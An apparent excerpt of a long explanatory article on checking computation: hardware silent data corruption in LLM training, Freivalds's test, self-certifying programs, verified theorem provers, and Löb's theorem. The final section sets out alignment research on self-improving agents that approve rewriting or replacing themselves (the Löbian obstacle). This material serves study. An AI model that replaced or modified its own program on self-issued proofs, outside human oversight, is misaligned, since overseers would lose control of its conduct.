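If the attacker alters both programs, each can accept the other regardless of what the reports contain, so someone else has to compare the reports with the original source. Imamura notes that an auditor can reconstruct the whole group from the source of just one program, but that source has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

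## Programs that check their answers on faulty processors

A trustworthy report can show that a machine has loaded the right code, but the processor may still get the arithmetic wrong. When hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Earlier research on it dealt mostly with radiation, which can flip a bit once and leave the chip undamaged. A processor chip contains several cores, which each execute instructions, and in 2021 engineers at Google and Facebook (now Meta) described silent data corruption caused by defective cores that had passed the manufacturer's tests.

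*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls these cores "mercurial". They are extremely rare, but a company with a large server fleet sees the disruption they cause often enough to recognise it as a separate problem. A defect may affect only one component of the core, so a small change to a program can greatly change how reliably it runs.

### How Facebook traced missing files to one core

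*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) describes a case in which files disappeared from a Facebook database. Before decompressing a file, the company's software calculated the file's size and skipped the file if the size was 0. The calculation sometimes returned 0 for files that weren't empty, so they never reached the output database.

The failures looked random because the job ran on many machines. The engineers logged every step and narrowed the problem down to one machine, whose own logs showed no fault. When they limited the program to a single thread, the errors became repeatable. They occurred on core 59, and only for certain numbers.

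The size calculation used a function that computes powers. The table gives some of the function's results on the defective processor, after the program truncated them to integers.

| Power | Result | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 0 | 156 |
| 1.1⁷⁸ | 1,692 | 1,692 |
| 1.1¹⁰⁷ | 32,809 | 26,854 |
| 1.1⁻³ | 1 | 0 |

The engineers needed the machine code to find the faulty instruction. The program was written in Scala, which the system translates into machine instructions only while the program runs, so they used a profiling tool to print those instructions. They reduced the first printout, which had 430,000 lines, to a 60-line program that still produced the error, then used it to find more machines with the same fault.

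### How common the faults are

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that microprocessors are "no longer entirely reliable". By 2021 Facebook had tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors. The estimated defect rate has changed little since. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly one device in a thousand, citing several large data-centre operators.

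Large language models are especially exposed to faulty processors because their training occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics processors, so if one in a thousand were defective, there would be about 16 defective processors. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), the training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta attributed six of these interruptions to silent data corruption, but that count excludes any corruption that went unnoticed. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it was training Gemini. Researchers were still citing Google's estimate in 2026, which suggests that companies have published little since.

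In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) cited the figures for silent corruption and also studied its effects on a model. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained the same model on both. A compiler fixed the order of instructions, so any difference in the results had to come from the hardware. Three of the 15 machines made no errors in the first experiment. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of values from one type of calculation were wrong.

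The damage was easy to overlook. In a single training step, the errors changed the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the model's weights, by at most about 5%. During initial training, the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, stayed close to that of the healthy machine, even though the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine. But when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the loss jumped on some machines, and in some cases the errors completely corrupted the weights.

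Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, planted errors in different parts of two small language models. Errors in the queries and keys, the values a model uses to calculate how much weight to give each earlier word, changed the loss only slightly at first but caused the largest differences at the end of training. Errors in most other parts caused bigger jumps in the loss, but later training largely undid them. A program that monitors only its own loss is therefore likely to miss some of the errors with the largest lasting effects.

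### Checking a product without repeating it

For some problems, a program can check an answer with much less work than it takes to find one. For example, it can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 with one multiplication, although finding those two factors takes many trial divisions. Doing every calculation twice would double the work, and the second run may repeat the first run's mistake.

In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test of this kind for products of matrices, which account for most of the work of training a language model. A matrix is a table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B combines a row of A with a column of B, and the usual method for tables with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications. To test whether a matrix C equals AB, Freivalds's test does the following:

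1. Choose a column r of n digits at random, each of them 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ.

Suppose a faulty core calculates this product:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of C should be 50. There are four possible choices of r.

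| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The test catches the error for two of the four choices of r, and for a wrong matrix of any size it catches the error for at least half of the choices. If C has a wrong entry in column j, changing only the j-th digit of any r changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr. The difference can't be zero both before and after the change, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error.

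A correct product always passes, while a wrong one has at most a 1/2 chance of passing a single round. With a fresh r each time, its chance of passing 20 rounds is at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take about 60 million. Computers usually round decimal numbers, so in practice the test has to allow small differences and can miss small errors.

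This bound holds for any wrong matrix, even one that an enemy designed, provided that r is chosen afterwards and the test itself runs correctly. It doesn't depend on what kinds of error are likely, unlike the detection rate of a self-test, which engineers estimate by planting faults.

### Checkers that question a program

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general definition in the late 1980s. A program checker receives a program P, an input x and P's answer for x, and may also run P on other inputs. If P is right on every input, the checker must accept the answer with high probability. If the answer for x is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject the answer.

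Blum also required the checker to take only a negligible fraction of P's running time on large inputs. This stops the checker from simply solving the problem again, and a checker that has to work differently is less likely to make the same mistake. Namjoshi and Zuck (2025) object in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* that this rule ties the checker to the speed of one particular program rather than to the problem it solves.

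One of Blum and Kannan's examples concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs G and H are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Suppose the program P reports that G and H are not isomorphic. The checker picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels, and runs P to see whether the result is isomorphic to G. If P is correct, it answers yes exactly when the checker picked G. If the two graphs are in fact isomorphic, their shuffled copies are indistinguishable, so P has only a 50% chance in each round of giving the answer that matches the checker's pick. The checker has to keep its random choice hidden from P, which is harder if the two share memory.

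Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get reliable answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs. For example, a program P might multiply by 7 and keep the last two digits, but return 0 instead of 84 for the input 12. Their method adds P's outputs for 12 − r and r, where r is a random number from 0 to 99, because 7 × 12 = 7 × (12 − r) + 7r. If r is 57, then 12 − r is −45, and adding 100 gives 55 without changing the last two digits of the answer. P returns 85 for 55 and 99 for 57, and the last two digits of their sum are 84.

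This fails only if r is 0 or 12, because P then has to process 12 itself. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs gives a wrong sum at most 2% of the time, whatever the input. Taking the majority of three such sums reduces this to about 0.12%. The method works only if P is right most of the time, which a self-tester can check without a list of right answers. It picks random numbers x and y and checks that P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). A program that multiplied everything by 8 would also pass, so the tester checks that P(x + 1) = P(x) + 7 too.

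### When the check runs on the faulty core

All these methods assume that the checker's own arithmetic, comparisons and random choices work. Freivalds's test accepts every matrix if the core's comparison circuit always reports equality. It also does so if the random number generator always returns zero, because both sides of the comparison are then zero.

Even a fault in multiplication alone can make the test accept a wrong product. Suppose the core always returns twice the right product, so that 3 × 4 gives 24 and every entry of the matrix C is doubled. For r = (1, 1), the faulty core calculates (22, 30) for Br and (164, 372) for both A(Br) and Cr. The two sides agree in this and every other round. A healthy core testing the same C would get (41, 93) for A(Br) and (82, 186) for Cr. A real core is unlikely to fail this neatly, but the example shows that the one-in-a-million bound no longer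 applies if the check is subject to the same fault.

Real defects are often less regular, so a program has a better chance of detecting them from the inside. Core 59 returned 0 for 1.1⁵³ every time the engineers repeated the calculation, so comparing two runs would not have revealed the error. But the core calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. If its multiplication works, a program can multiply that result by 1.1, get 156, and detect the fault by comparing the two answers for 1.1⁵³.

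Vavelidou and colleagues tested how well repeating instructions detects processor errors. Their tool duplicates many of a program's instructions, runs both copies on the same core and compares the results. The comparison can detect only inconsistent errors, in which the same instruction gives different results for the same inputs. If a defect always causes the same wrong answer, both copies produce it and the tool misses the error.

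They ran the tool on more than 3,000 suspect servers at Google. Versions of Google's own test programs with repeated instructions caught 89 defective servers, including 31 that the programs' original checks missed. The original checks caught six that repetition missed. Further programs brought the total to 100. Most of these defects, then, unlike the one in core 59, gave inconsistent results when a calculation was repeated. The sample is probably not typical of all defects, because manufacturers can find consistent errors more easily and discard those chips before they reach a data centre.

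The results also show why detecting an error is easier than correcting it. On 14 servers that the researchers studied closely, only the first copy was wrong in 31.3% of the detected cases, only the second was wrong in 44.7%, and both were wrong in different ways in 24%. A mismatch shows that the core is faulty, but a program that kept the second result would usually keep a wrong one.

Some defences for training also rely mainly on repeating calculations. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, recalculate the latest training step after detecting a suspicious change to a model's weights. Xia and colleagues calculate the queries and keys twice and compare short summaries of the results. For most other parts of the model, they measure how much each processor changes the size of its signals and compare this with the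 median for the other processors. These two checks and a third for the gradients increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76% on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

Calculating twice works only if a fault doesn't affect both runs in the same way. That is a reasonable assumption for the errors Xia and colleagues planted, which disappeared after one calculation. Their experiments don't show what would happen on a processor like core 59, whose error comes back every time. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by always making the comparison on the healthy machine.

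### More cores and a vote

A second core is a better check than a second run, because it probably doesn't have the same defect. When two cores disagree, however, a program can't tell from the disagreement which one is right. With three cores it can take the majority answer. If each core is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3$$

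If p is 1 in 1,000, this is about 3 in a million. But suppose a shared cause, such as a design error in that type of chip, makes all three cores wrong in 1 case out of 10,000. The combined risk is then about 1 in 9,700, and adding more cores of the same type can't bring it below 1 in 10,000. Both inertial units on the Ariane 5 rocket, for example, stopped because of the same unexpected value, and a third identical unit would have stopped too.

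The component that counts the votes can also fail. John von Neumann, who helped design the first electronic computers, addressed this problem in lectures in 1952. He assumed that every component, including those that count votes, has a small probability of failing each time it operates. His solution avoided depending on any single component.

Von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same signal, and each gate with many copies. After a calculation, some of the wires in a bundle carry the wrong signal. A restoring layer then mixes the wires at random and feeds them in threes into majority gates, whose outputs form the next bundle. If a fraction δ of the wires is wrong and each majority gate fails with probability ε, the expected fraction of wrong wires after the layer is

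$$\delta'=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3\delta^2-2\delta^3)$$

If gates fail 0.5% of the time, successive layers of them reduce the share of wrong wires in a bundle from 10% to about 3.3%, then 0.8%, then 0.5%. The share can't fall much further because the gates in the last layer also fail. But the majority in a large bundle is then almost certain to be right. Von Neumann showed that larger bundles can make the risk of a wrong majority arbitrarily small, as long as the components fail rarely enough, though a bundle may need thousands of wires.

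This is a strong answer to the worry that every check needs another check, because no part of the circuit has to be perfect, but it assumes that components fail independently. If a power fault disturbs a whole bundle at once, the majority can be wrong however many wires there are. A program can count how often its copies disagree, but the count misses mistakes that all the copies share, which voting can't correct either. Something outside the bundle also has to read the final majority, and if that is a single component, its failures limit the reliability of the result.

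### Answers that come with a justification

Another way to avoid trusting the processor is to give somebody else the means to check its answer. Namjoshi and Zuck call a program self-certifying if each run produces an answer together with a certificate, which a separate program called a validator can check. The validator must be sound, meaning that it accepts a certificate only if the answer meets the specification. If x is the input, y the answer and w the certificate, then

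$$V(x,y,w)=\text{true}\ \Longrightarrow\ y\text{ is a correct answer for }x$$

A validator that rejects everything is sound but useless, so it should also accept certificates for as many correct answers as possible.

A sorting program that receives 30, 10, 20, for example, should return 10, 20, 30. A check that the numbers never decrease would accept 10, 10, 10, so the program also returns each number's position in the original list, here 2, 3, 1. The validator checks that the numbers are in order, that each one matches the number at its stated position, and that no position appears twice. It rejects 10, 10, 10 because the original list has a 10 only at position 2, which would have to appear three times. The validator's work grows only in proportion to the length of the list, and the validator is short enough that Namjoshi and Zuck proved it correct with a proof assistant.

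Self-certification can save much effort for larger programs. One team needed more than a year of expert work and about 10,000 lines of proof to verify a 1,000-line part of a compiler. Another team made a similar part self-certifying with 200 extra lines of code and three weeks of work by one person. However, a certificate covers only the run that produced it, while a proof covers every possible run.

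The same validator works for every sorting program, whatever method it uses. An accepted certificate therefore shows that the answer is right, but not that the program followed the algorithm its designer intended. This is enough for many users, because a right answer remains right even if it came from a defective core or the wrong program. The validator still has to run on a working machine, but since the certificate depends only on the specification, several people can check it on different machines.

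The program for greatest common divisors can justify its answers too. For 48 and 18 it returns 6 together with the numbers −1 and 3, because

$$6=(-1)\times 48+3\times 18$$

The validator checks this equation and confirms that 6 divides both 48 and 18. Any number that divides both must also divide the right-hand side, 6, so no common divisor can be larger. Unlike the self-test, which covered only the one case with a stored answer, this check works for every pair of numbers.

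In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to justify its answers to this problem. A model is self-proving if a verifier, which may query it over several rounds, usually accepts its answers. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it accepts a wrong answer with at most a small probability s, even from a far more powerful system designed to deceive it. If the verifier accepts a model's answers on a fraction β of inputs, the model is right on at least a fraction β − s.

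The researchers trained the model on records of exchanges that the verifier had accepted. In a second version, they added intermediate steps to these records.

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Accepted exchanges | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted exchanges with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

The model trained only on answers was right slightly more often, but a user couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong. A user of the last model can rely on the answers that the verifier accepts and look elsewhere for the remaining 3% or so.

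The guarantee covers the answer, regardless of what happened inside the model. Even if a defective chip had corrupted the model's weights during training, any answer the verifier accepted would almost certainly be right. The method relies on the verifier, which Amit and colleagues describe as a simple algorithm in a trustworthy environment. The method also needs an exact definition of a right answer, which exists for greatest common divisors but not for a request such as summarising a book. Namjoshi and Zuck list certifying machine-learning models for such imprecise tasks as an open problem.

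## A theorem prover verified down to its machine code

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, helps people write proofs in a formal logic and checks every step. Namjoshi and Zuck used one to prove their validator for sorted lists correct, but a proof assistant is also a program and can contain mistakes. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison recalls an announcement that a theorem prover had solved an open mathematical problem, but the result turned out to come from a bug in the prover.

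A prover is sound if everything it proves is true. Most provers are large programs, so many designers put the rules of the logic into a small part called the kernel and allow only the kernel to create theorems. If the code that searches for proofs has a bug, the kernel rejects any faulty steps it produces. HOL Light, whose kernel is about 400 lines long, works this way. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains that this kernel checks every theorem completely, however long the proof.

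Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, list three things a theorem prover needs: a sound logic, source code that follows the logic, and a runtime that executes the source code correctly. A runtime is the software that runs programs in a language such as OCaml or Lisp. Its source code can be 15 to 50 megabytes, far larger than any small kernel, and people usually assume that it works.

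### Eleven proof checkers

Jared Davis designed the theorem prover Milawa, which he presented in his 2009 dissertation, to start with a simple proof checker and replace it with more powerful ones. The first checker accepts only proofs that spell out every step in the basic rules of the logic. For example, turning "A or B" into "B or A" takes three lines:

1. A ∨ B (given)
2. ¬A ∨ A (true for every formula A)
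3. B ∨ A (from lines 1 and 2, by the rule that A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C together give B ∨ C)

Longer proofs repeat such derivations so often that they become unmanageable. A more powerful checker could accept the change from A ∨ B to B ∨ A as a single step. Milawa's kernel has a command that installs a new checker, but the user first has to prove a statement called the fidelity claim, and the current checker has to accept the proof. Roughly, the claim is that for every proof x that the new checker accepts, there is a proof p of the same formula that the original checker would accept:

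$$\text{New}(x)\Longrightarrow\exists p\,\big(\text{Original}(p)\ \wedge\ \text{conclusion}(p)=\text{conclusion}(x)\big)$$

The three lines above show how to construct p for the single-step rule. The new checker shortens proofs without making any new formula provable.

Davis repeated this until Milawa had eleven checkers. The second adds 26 rules, and the last can apply a whole series of proof-finding methods as one step. The proof justifying the second checker took up 1.7 gigabytes. To show how much the later checkers help, Davis and Myreen constructed a proof of one moderately difficult theorem for each checker.

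| Checker | Size of the proof, in millions of data pairs | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Construction failed after using more than 25 gigabytes | |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | 4,310 | 1.5 hours |
| 6 | 426 | 46 minutes |
| 9 | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 3 minutes |

The fidelity claim is about a function defined in Milawa's logic, but the computer runs a Lisp program that is supposed to compute that function. *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover*, by Myreen and Davis, quotes Harrison calling the step from one to the other "a glaring leap of faith". Milawa's kernel gives Lisp the same definition that it adds to the logic, so the program matches the function if the runtime follows the definition correctly.

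### What the soundness theorem states

Trusting the last checker in the chain only requires trusting the kernel and the runtime. Magnus Myreen and Davis verified both with a different prover, HOL4. Existing Lisp runtimes were too complicated to verify, so they wrote a new one, Jitawa, which consists of about 8,200 lines of verified machine code.

Myreen and Davis published the complete result in 2014 in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. They could prove Milawa's logic sound in HOL4 because HOL4's logic is considerably stronger. They defined what it means for a Milawa formula to be true and showed that the rules of inference lead only to true formulas.

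Their final theorem assumes that Jitawa's machine code is in memory, that there is enough free memory to run it, and that the processor behaves according to their model. The input is the text of Milawa's kernel, followed by a call to its main function with any commands. The theorem guarantees that the program either stops with an error message or finishes successfully, in which case every formula it has printed as a theorem is true.

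Because this covers all possible commands, no sequence of new checkers can make Milawa print "true equals false" as a theorem. A user also can't forge such a line by defining a function that prints it, because functions in Milawa's logic can't use the print instruction.

A program that always stopped with an error message would satisfy the theorem too. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by running Milawa on Jitawa through the whole sequence of checkers, which took about five days. An ordinary Lisp system did the same work in 16 hours.

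The verification revealed two errors, neither of which would have let Milawa prove something false. A table that records how many inputs each function takes had a harmless omission, and the kernel accepted some definitions with malformed lists of inputs. Davis and Myreen think the second error could have caused unpredictable behavior on an ordinary Lisp system. Both errors appeared in the text of Davis's dissertation, and many careful readers had missed them, even though Davis had deliberately kept the kernel simple. The whole project took about four person-years.

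### What the theorem assumes

Davis and Myreen agree with Fetzer that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. Their theorem covers only what Milawa would do on a machine that works correctly, and even that depends on several assumptions.

A bug in HOL4 could have made the proof possible, or the software or hardware that ran HOL4 could have failed. Davis and Myreen trust HOL4's own code because it has a small kernel and a well-known logic. They think a bug in the software beneath it is more likely.

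The definitions could also be wrong. If the HOL4 definition of a true Milawa formula contained a mistake, the theorem could be correctly proved and still not mean what people took it to mean. Milawa could not rule out such a mistake by any computation of its own. This is the same problem as with the logic gate, except that here a person can check by reading the definitions.

The processor model covers about 50 kinds of instruction. For example, the three bytes 48 03 18 make the processor fetch a number from memory and add it to a register. The model specifies the register's new value, the status flags, and the position of the next instruction, three bytes further on. Researchers tested an earlier 32-bit version extensively against real processors, but tested the 64-bit version used for Milawa less thoroughly. A defective core such as Facebook's core 59 doesn't follow any such model, so the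 theorem doesn't guarantee what Milawa prints on it.

The theorem also assumes that the machine has loaded the right code. An unverified C program of about 200 lines reserves the memory and starts Jitawa. The operating system has to read the input, display the output and keep other programs out of that memory. Hardware attestation could give an outside observer evidence that the machine loaded the verified bytes, but a theorem printed by Milawa could not.

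### HOL Light's proof about itself

Harrison tried something closer to a self-check in 2006, when he used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so Harrison proved two slightly different results instead.

| System that gives the proof | System that it proves consistent |
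|---|---|
| HOL Light | HOL Light without its axiom of infinity |
| HOL Light with an extra axiom about large sets | HOL Light |

The axiom of infinity guarantees that there are infinitely many basic objects. Without it, there might be only one basic object and two truth values. There would then be four functions from truth values to truth values, and every other type built in this way would also be finite. A single infinite set can contain all these finite collections, so ordinary HOL Light can describe the weaker system from outside and prove it consistent.

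With the axiom of infinity, the basic objects must form an infinite set. The functions from these objects to truth values form a larger infinite set, the functions from that set to truth values form a still larger one, and so on forever. HOL Light can't prove that any set is big enough to hold the whole series, so Harrison adds an axiom that one exists. This axiom is uncontroversial because it follows from standard set theory.

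Even if neither result verifies the actual HOL Light, Harrison argues that they cover most practical worries, because almost all known implementation bugs in this family of provers involved renaming variables. For example, a function might take a truth value called x and always return a different variable, also called x but of an unspecified type. If somebody then sets that type to truth values, the two variables become identical and the function returns its input. The kernel must rename one of them to prevent this. A mistake here would produce a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, and Harrison proved that the renaming method is correct.

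Harrison's model of the kernel left out the rules for adding new definitions and simplified some features of OCaml, the language the kernel is written in. OCaml also allowed programs to change text after creating it, which weakened the protection around theorems. *Metamath Zero* (2019) lists this weakness among the gaps in Harrison's result, along with the unverified translation from OCaml code into HOL Light's logic.

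Later researchers tried to close these gaps with CakeML, a programming language in the same family as OCaml. Myreen, Owens and Kumar reported in 2013 that they had verified versions of each kernel function. They still had to extend Harrison's soundness proof and prove that the language would protect the kernel from the rest of the prover. *HOL with Definitions*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, extended the proof to the rules for definitions. Kumar (2016) describes a verified CakeML compiler and a verified kernel designed to run with it.

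In 2022 Myreen and other members of the group completed Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. They proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic, which people use for a wide range of mathematics. Milawa's correctness proof had already covered its machine code, but for a weaker logic.

### Type checkers, Rocq and Lean

In some provers, a theorem is a type and its proof is a program of that type, so the kernel is a type checker. An ordinary type checker makes sure, for example, that a function that takes a number isn't given text. In these provers, a type can also be a complete specification, such as "a sorted list with the same elements as the input".

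In 2012, the designers of F\* certified its type checker by writing it in F\* itself, with a type that required it to accept a program only if a valid derivation existed. They then ran the checker on its own code and exported the resulting derivation to another prover, Coq (now called Rocq), which checked it. After that, people could use the F\* checker without running Coq each time. The designers called this "self-certification", but unlike in Namjoshi and Zuck's use of the word, the certificate covers the checker in general, not just one of its answers.

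Rocq's kernel is more complicated than HOL Light's. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported that people had found about one critical bug in it per year. They wrote a type checker for most of the kernel's language and proved in Rocq that the checker follows the rules of the logic. Because of Gödel's theorem, they had to assume some properties of the logic, including that its calculations always end.

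Extending a prover's kernel can introduce soundness bugs, as happened with Lean, another widely used prover. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4's developers added features to the kernel, such as built-in arithmetic on very large numbers, partly to make it faster, and some soundness bugs appeared. Lean4Lean is a separate checker for Lean 4, written in Lean so that people can prove things about it. Its proof of correctness was only partly finished when the paper appeared.

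### Why an unsound prover's word can still be useful

An unsound prover could also certify itself, which is the obvious objection to all self-proofs. *Metamath Zero* describes a prover that proves itself correct as a kind of circular proof. A hypothetical bug in Milawa's first checker shows how bad this could be. One of the checker's rules allows a proof to go from B to A ∨ B. Suppose a programmer's mistake made the checker also accept the reverse step, from A ∨ B to B.

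1. ¬S ∨ S (true for every formula S)
2. S (by the faulty rule)

This proves any formula S, including "this checker is sound". The objection is right if all anyone learns is that the checker accepted some proof of its own soundness.

However, the checker doesn't accept this formula without a proof, and somebody has to write one. An honest programmer who tries to prove the checker correct goes through its rules one by one. For the faulty rule, the programmer has to show that B is provable whenever A ∨ B is. This is false, so the attempt gets stuck and exposes the mistake, unless the proof happens to use the faulty rule itself. Davis and Myreen found the two errors in Milawa's kernel during such an attempt, although they were working in HOL4. A self-proof is therefore a good way to find accidental errors, but it doesn't protect against someone who has deliberately altered the prover to accept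 its own certificate.

Harrison considers the same objection and thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would happen to affect the consistency proof. His stronger answer is that HOL Light can record its proofs in a form that another prover, Isabelle/HOL, can check. The two provers have similar logics but very different internal designs, so they are unlikely to have the same implementation bug.

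As with the certificates for sorted lists, other people can check a proof on a different machine. In the invented example, a correct checker would reject line 2 immediately. Milawa's first proof checker is only 800 lines long, so an independent programmer could write another one and run it on a different kind of processor.

It also matters how much of the original system the second check reuses. *AXLE* (2026), which describes an online service for Lean, gives an example of a program adding a proof of a false statement to Lean's collection of theorems while the kernel's checking is switched off. The service's own verification function accepts the statement because it assumes the kernel has already checked everything in the collection. Another tool, lean4checker, rechecks the whole collection with the kernel from a clean state and rejects the statement. It still relies on Lean's kernel, so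 a bug there could affect both checks, whereas a separate kernel such as Lean4Lean might catch it.

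## Reasoning systems that try to prove their own reasoning sound

Harrison could not use HOL Light to prove HOL Light consistent, so he either weakened the system he was studying or strengthened the one he was using. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that some change of this kind is unavoidable. The same limit affects a program that has to decide whether to rely on conclusions it hasn't reached yet, for example when it considers replacing itself with a newer version.

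### Gödel's theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory, which consists of rules of deduction and a list of axioms that a program could print. Suppose that T contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, which is possible because people can code formulas and proofs as numbers. Write □P for "T proves P" and T ⊢ P for the fact that it does. T is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent T cannot prove this about itself:

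$$\text{If } T \text{ is consistent, then } T\nvdash\neg\Box(0=1)$$

The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent, in T, to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it would also prove □G, because the proof of G can be checked in T, and □G contradicts G. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G". The second half of that sentence is equivalent to G, so if T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

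Consistency is a modest thing to ask for. Someone who relies on a prover wants it to be sound, so that for every P, if T proves P, then P is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this only in the cases where it is useless:

$$\text{If } T\vdash(\Box P\rightarrow P),\ \text{then } T\vdash P$$

For example, Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. Unless T proves the conjecture, T can't even prove the statement "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true."

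Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in four steps:

1. Suppose T proves □P → P. Make a new theory by adding ¬P to T as an axiom.
2. The new theory proves ¬□P, which means that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, then adding ¬P to T cannot cause a contradiction. The new theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the new theory is inconsistent. T therefore contradicts ¬P, which means that T proves P.

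A theory that proved □P → P for every P would prove every P, including 0 = 1. Anyone who has a proof in T can still check its steps and accept its conclusion, but it is difficult to justify accepting proofs that nobody has seen yet.

### An agent that considers a successor

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an agent that has to do this. The agent has a default action, which might be to do nothing. A component that its designers don't fully trust suggests another action a, along with a proof in T of the statement Good(a), which means that a can be expected to do at least as well as the default. The agent checks the proof, then takes action a if the proof is valid and the default action if it isn't.

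People who believe that T is sound can see that this agent never does worse than its default, at least in expectation. Now suppose the suggested action is to replace the agent's program with a faster one that works in the same way and uses the same T. The agent needs a proof that its successor will choose well, and the natural argument goes like this:

1. The successor's source code shows that it will either take the default action or take an action a for which it has found a proof of Good(a).
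2. If it takes the default, it does as well as the default.
3. If it has found a proof, then □Good(a) is true.
4. Therefore Good(a) is true.

The last step requires □Good(a) → Good(a) for every action the successor might choose. The agent can't check the successor's proofs one by one, because they will depend on observations that nobody has made yet. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this general statement, it also proves Good(a) for every action, however destructive. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the default would then be the worst policy available.

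If T is an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the argument stops at step 4 and the agent rejects the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. It applies even to an exact copy of the agent, because the argument doesn't depend on how the successor differs. Fallenstein and Soares find the same obstacle in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. They later worked on the wider problem under the name Vingean reflection. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New report* (2015) connects Vingean reflection with keeping self-improving machines aligned with human interests.

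Simply allowing the agent to trust its successor leads to a different failure. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't mind when. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. Its later self reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC avoids it because it can't complete the argument for waiting, so it takes its default action and presses the button.

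### Trusting a weaker theory or fewer statements

One remedy is to let each agent trust only successors that use a weaker theory. The theories can form a sequence in which T₀ is ZFC and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅. After seven replacements, the agent uses ZFC and can't approve another successor this way. A designer could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but every improvement to the agent would still weaken its logic.

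Fallenstein found a sequence of sound theories in which the indices go up instead, so an agent can approve successors indefinitely. However, each theory proves the next one correct only for statements of the form "for every time t, P holds up to t", where a program can check whether P holds up to t. "The machine never exceeds its permitted temperature" has this form, but "Somebody will press the button at some time" does not, so these theories don't support the reasoning that led the agent to wait forever.

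A claim about total reward can fit this form if later rewards count for less. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent weights them by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Everything after the tenth step can then add at most 1/1,024 to the total, so a claim about the infinite total becomes a series of claims about finite times. This construction doesn't help an agent whose goal doesn't allow such discounting.

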